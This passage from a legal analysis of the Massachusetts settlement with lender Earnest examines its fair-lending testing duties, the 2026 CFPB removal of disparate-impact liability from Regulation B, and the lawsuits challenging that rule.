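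The assurance defines "fair lending testing" to include the reports, documentation and analysis that go with a test. It does not specify which groups to compare, how to measure fairness or how large a gap between groups is allowed. Metrey described the duty as annual disparate impact testing. That is a natural reading, since the office had accused Earnest of failing to do such testing, but the terms do not use the phrase "disparate impact". The omission became more important when the federal lending rules changed in 2026.

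This leaves Earnest with a lot of discretion. Black and colleagues found that lenders used different measures of disparity and different thresholds for investigating one. An adverse impact ratio of 0.87, about the same as the ratio between the two groups of schools in Earnest's 2020 figures, would prompt an investigation at a lender with a threshold of 0.9 but not at one with a threshold of 0.8. One institution in the study compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and considered a model low risk if it did not widen the historical gap. A model could pass that test every year while approving far fewer Black applicants than White ones.

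Several experts told American Banker (*In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*) that lenders would try to game any metric regulators prescribed, which is an argument for leaving out a number. But some of the people Black and colleagues interviewed wanted regulators to set a number, because without one they had to argue with coworkers over how much accuracy to give up for a fairer model.

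The terms also do not expressly require Earnest to search for less discriminatory models. Such a search helps answer the last question in the disparate impact test, which is whether a fairer alternative exists. The CFPB endorsed these searches in its fair lending report for 2023 (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024). *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) goes further and argues for a legal duty to make a reasonable search. On this view, a lender can hardly call its model necessary if reasonable effort would have turned up an equally accurate and less harmful one.

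Earnest could search in very different ways. In most of the methods that Black and colleagues heard about, lenders removed one input at a time, retrained the model and checked whether the disparity shrank. A few firms built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest among those that performed within 1% or 2% of the original. The second method examines far more options, including combinations of changes that the first would miss.

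Upstart's case suggests that even an express search for a less discriminatory model may not settle whether a lender should adopt one. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center, Upstart's monitor, Relman Colfax, proposed such a model, which Upstart rejected as too damaging to accuracy. Upstart offered its own alternative, but the monitor did not validate the company's claims about it. In the last of its four public reports, Relman Colfax traced the impasse to a disagreement over how to decide whether an alternative performs comparably to the existing model. The Earnest assurance leaves that question open too, and Earnest has no independent monitor. Earnest can do all of its compliance review itself or hire outsiders to help, in which case it must tell the office who they are and what they are doing.

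The office can still challenge Earnest. Earnest must "test, monitor, train, retrain, or otherwise modify" its models to ensure they comply with fair lending law, so it cannot ignore a bad result. If that law requires a search for less discriminatory models, this duty probably includes one. The office can also request raw data on Massachusetts consumers and run its own tests with any measure it chooses. This power is probably its strongest check on Earnest, if it has the staff and interest to use it.

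The reporting may also matter more than the threat of a lawsuit. People at lenders told Black and colleagues that routine regulatory examinations drove their fair lending work much more than private litigation did. Earnest's reports to the office are a limited version of such examinations.

If the office believes Earnest has broken the terms, it must first notify the company, allow ten days for a response and meet with the company within two weeks of the notice. After that, the office can go to the Suffolk County superior court, which keeps jurisdiction to enforce or modify the assurance. The office could easily prove that Earnest had not tested at all, but it would find it much harder to show that Earnest had chosen too weak a test.

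### The release

In return, the office "fully and finally" released Earnest from the Attorney General's civil claims over the alleged conduct up to the filing date. The release also covers Earnest's employees, parent company and affiliates, and therefore Navient. It does not cover later conduct or matters outside the allegations, such as targeted advertising. Earnest may not present the settlement as the office's approval of its practices.

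Nobody else gave up any claims, so a rejected applicant, a federal agency or another state could still sue over the same lending, although time limits may rule out claims about the oldest loans. The Attorney General's release is not entirely secure, because Section 5 of Chapter 93A lets the office reopen a settled matter. If Campbell or a successor tried to reopen this one over the same conduct, a court would have to decide whether the release or the statute prevailed.

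## The 2026 change in federal lending rules and the legal basis of the Earnest case

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." Trump directed agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of statutes and regulations that include such liability, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Consumer groups, vendors sue CFPB over changes to fair lending enforcement* (2026). He also told the US Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact laws. But an executive order cannot change a statute and does not bind state officials.

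Campbell announced the Earnest settlement eleven weeks later. Lawyers noticed the contrast with federal policy, and Paul Hastings titled its client alert *Disparate Impact Lives*. Campbell was still relying on federal law at that point, though, because Regulation B recognized disparate impact until 2026.

### The end of the "effects test"

The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original Regulation B, added disparate impact to it in 1977 as the "effects test." The official commentary set out the usual questions about business need and less harmful alternatives. The CFPB kept this test when it took over the regulation in 2011.

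In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing the effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal without changing its substance. The final rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), came out on April 22, 2026, and took effect on July 21. Regulation B now states that the effects test does not apply under ECOA. The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted special lending programs for disadvantaged groups, but neither change bears on the allegations against Earnest.

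Disparate treatment remains illegal, including through a proxy. A neutral criterion violates ECOA if a lender designs or applies it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. A lender therefore cannot use schools' default rates for the purpose of turning away Black graduates. But if it uses them to predict defaults and Black graduates fare worse as a result, the CFPB no longer considers that a violation, even if another variable would predict defaults equally well with less harm.

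### The argument over ECOA's wording

The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. The CFPB based its argument on *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case. The Court held in that case that an antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions, not just the mindset of the people acting, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act has such language, making it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA has no comparable phrase. It forbids lenders to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race or another listed characteristic, which the CFPB reads as a ban on intentional discrimination only.

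Another part of the Fair Housing Act, section 805(a) on home loans, makes this argument harder. Like ECOA, it bans discrimination without mentioning effects, but the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replied that the Court had barely explained this holding and had relied on an older case about a statute with explicit language on effects in a nearby provision. It also pointed to an exemption in section 805 for appraisers who consider factors other than race and the other protected characteristics. That exemption would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. The CFPB said ECOA's exemptions instead excuse what would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as considering an applicant's age in a scoring system.

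A court might accept this distinction, but it would have to interpret two very similar bans on lending discrimination differently because of the clauses around them.

The legislative history favors the CFPB's opponents. A Senate committee wrote in a 1976 report that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices." The committee cited *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case in which the Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact. Some supporters of the new rule answered that Congress had written ECOA's basic ban two years before the report. But Congress reenacted the whole statute in 1976, when it added race and national origin, so the report is good evidence of what legislators meant by the protections at issue in the Earnest case. The CFPB's main answer was that the text matters more than committee reports.

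Opponents also cited ECOA's rule on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was "intentional." They argued that some violations must therefore be unintentional. This is weaker evidence, because ECOA also includes procedural duties, such as sending refusal notices, that a lender can violate by accident.

The CFPB counted two federal appeals courts that had found disparate impact liability under ECOA and two that had assumed it without deciding. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the first two rulings on other grounds. The CFPB said neither of the courts that found liability had analyzed the statute's text. A federal judge in Massachusetts also allowed a disparate impact claim under ECOA in *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), but that decision does not bind other judges.

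The CFPB's reading of ECOA is not final either, because the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* requires courts to decide for themselves what a statute means. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) explains that a borrower can still bring a disparate impact claim under ECOA but must persuade a judge to reject the CFPB's interpretation. A borrower who does so may still not win damages, because ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

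### The debate over race-conscious lending

The main policy objection to disparate impact liability is that it pushes lenders to consider race in their decisions. To avoid liability, a lender has to estimate how its policies affect each racial group, and it may then change a policy because of the results. The CFPB argued that this encourages, and in some cases may require, lenders to balance outcomes by race, which raises constitutional concerns. It quoted Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote in 2009 that disparate impact rules in employment "place a racial thumb on the scales."

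The strength of the objection depends on what the lender changes. Suppose a lender finds that giving applicants points for their school lowers the approval rate for Black applicants. It could add points to every Black applicant's score, but that would be disparate treatment, which is illegal under ECOA with or without the effects test. Or it could stop counting the school for everyone. Two applicants with the same finances would then get the same score whatever their race. The lender would have considered race in choosing the formula, but not in scoring any individual. Critics such as Scalia see even that as a problem, while defenders see it as a normal way to remove an unnecessary barrier.

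Opponents of the CFPB's rule said the bureau had given no examples of lenders considering protected characteristics to avoid liability. They also argued that credit differs from college admissions because approving one person does not take a place from another. The second argument is only partly true, because if dropping a variable makes a model less accurate, the lender may raise rates for other borrowers to cover its losses. The old effects test allowed for this by letting a lender keep a variable it needed if no alternative worked as well.

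Many opponents also told the CFPB that disparate impact is especially important for automated models, where intentional discrimination is hard to prove. The CFPB replied that liability could burden the developers and users of AI and hinder models that would expand access to credit. But in its view, Congress had already decided the question of liability in the text of ECOA.

Some lenders that supported the rule wanted the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' demographics to check for discrimination, partly because state laws might require it. The CFPB declined, saying that guidance on compliance with ECOA would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws. A lender like Earnest, which has promised a state that it will test its models, therefore has no federal assurance about how it may do so.

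### The two lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, sued the CFPB and its acting director, Russell Vought, in federal court in Washington, DC, on May 27, 2026. The other plaintiffs in National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) are Rise Economy and two fair lending compliance firms, BLDS and SolasAI. The plaintiffs' lawyers include Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored Upstart.

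According to NCLC, the plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts ECOA and that Vought lacked the authority to issue it. They also object to the rulemaking process, including the 32-day comment period and what they consider an inadequate analysis of costs and benefits.

The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule. The blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) found this noteworthy given the stakes. Judge Beryl Howell scheduled written arguments through January 12, 2027, so a decision before then is unlikely. The losing side will probably appeal to the D.C. Circuit. That court has assumed without deciding that ECOA covers disparate impact, but the CFPB noted that the court also pointed out the statute's lack of language on effects. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority there may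 well side with the CFPB.

The second suit began on October 29, 2026, in federal court in Massachusetts. The plaintiffs are the National Urban League, a civil rights organization, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations, whose members work in underserved neighborhoods. They challenge all three parts of the rule. NCLC, which represents them with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). An appeal would go to the First Circuit, which the CFPB did not list among the appeals courts that have addressed the question.

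Neither court appears to have ruled yet. If a judge strikes the rule down on procedural grounds, the old text of Regulation B may return, but whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims will remain unsettled. If the Supreme Court adopts the CFPB's reading, those claims will end, including the ones that state officials bring through Chapter 93A.

### Which allegations depend on disparate impact

The CFPB calls its reading the "best reading" of the statute, not a new policy. If it is right, ECOA did not ban disparate impact in 2015 either, when Earnest began using the Cohort Default Rate in refinancing. The effect on the case would differ from one allegation to the next:

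| Allegation | Legal basis in the assurance | Effect if the CFPB's reading prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the Cohort Default Rate | ECOA through Chapter 93A; Chapter 93A directly | ECOA claim fails; direct claim remains but is weaker |
| Green card rule | ECOA through Chapter 93A; Chapter 93A directly | ECOA claim fails; direct claim remains |
| Inaccurate refusal notices | ECOA's notice rules through Chapter 93A; Chapter 93A directly | None |
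| Overrides without a policy | Chapter 93A directly | None |
| Failure to test | Chapter 93A directly, with a reference to ECOA | Partly weaker |

The 2026 change would weaken the Cohort Default Rate allegation the most. To keep the ECOA claim, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office would have to show that Earnest deliberately used the rate as a proxy for race, which it never alleged. The 2012 and 2014 federal warnings would not be enough, because a lender can know that a variable may harm Black applicants without choosing it for that reason.

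The office's ECOA claim about the green card rule has similar problems. The office cited section 1002.6 of Regulation B, the section the CFPB rewrote. Even before the amendment, that section expressly allowed lenders to consider immigration status. The office probably has a better argument directly under Chapter 93A, that it was unfair to refuse people automatically without considering whether they could repay.

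A lender that refuses a loan must give specific and accurate reasons, whether or not its decision discriminated against anyone. NCLC lists the notice rules among the parts of Regulation B that the CFPB left unchanged. The claim about Earnest's refusal notices is the most secure of the claims based on ECOA. It is also the easiest to apply to other lenders' AI models, because the Attorney General's office would not need data on race to prove it.

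The allegation about overrides does not depend on ECOA, so the federal amendment does not affect it. A court might still have rejected the allegation, since Chapter 93A does not explicitly require lenders to be consistent.

The failure-to-test claim falls in between. The office brought it under Chapter 93A, but began by stating that Earnest had a duty to comply with fair lending laws "such as ECOA," then faulted Earnest specifically for not testing for disparate impact. If disparate impact is legal under ECOA, it is harder to explain why failing to test for it is unfair. The office could still argue that consumers expect a lender to check its models for deliberate proxies, or that Chapter 93A itself forbids unjustified disparate impact.

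### Whether state law can fill the gap

Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reminded lenders that state laws and the Fair Housing Act may still impose disparate impact liability. The CFPB acknowledged this too and did not try to override those state laws in its rule. NCLC listed Massachusetts among several states with strong laws on credit discrimination. It also reported that New York's financial regulator had reminded lenders that disparate impact may violate state law, and that Maryland had added a ban on discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026.

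The protection is less certain, however, for student loans in Massachusetts. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other housing credit, not student loans. The Attorney General's office made no claim against Earnest under Chapter 151B. In the 2013 text of that chapter, the general credit clause did not list race.

Massachusetts courts have accepted disparate impact claims outside employment, at least in housing. In *Burbank Apartments Tenant Association v. Kargman* (2016), the state's highest court held that tenants could bring such claims under Chapter 151B, although it upheld the dismissal of the complaint before it. The ruling would be more useful to a borrower challenging a mortgage lender than to a graduate refused student loan refinancing because of her school.

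The office's remaining option is to rely on Chapter 93A alone, as it did in its direct claim about the Cohort Default Rate. No court tested that claim, and the federal interpretations of unfairness that guide Massachusetts courts offer little support for this approach. In 2023, a federal judge in Texas rejected the CFPB's attempt to treat discrimination as an unfair practice under a different statute. Massachusetts courts can read their own law more broadly, but the office would have to persuade them to do so.

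### Earnest's duties after the amendment

The amendment does not release Earnest from the settlement. Earnest waived its right to challenge the validity of the assurance, which has no clause ending the company's duties if federal law changes. Earnest could ask the Suffolk County court to modify the terms. The bans on using school rank and the Cohort Default Rate would be hard to challenge on the ground that ECOA had changed, because they apply whether or not those variables cause a disparate impact.

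The testing duty is more open to challenge because it exists to ensure compliance with the law, and the assurance cites ECOA and Regulation B alongside Massachusetts consumer protection law. Earnest's first report was due before the amendment took effect, but its later reports will cover a period in which Regulation B no longer recognizes disparate impact. Earnest could argue that it now needs to test only for disparate treatment, and the Attorney General's office could answer that Chapter 93A still requires more.

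The federal decision to drop disparate impact might even have given Earnest a reason to test its models again, since a change in regulatory guidance can be a trigger event.
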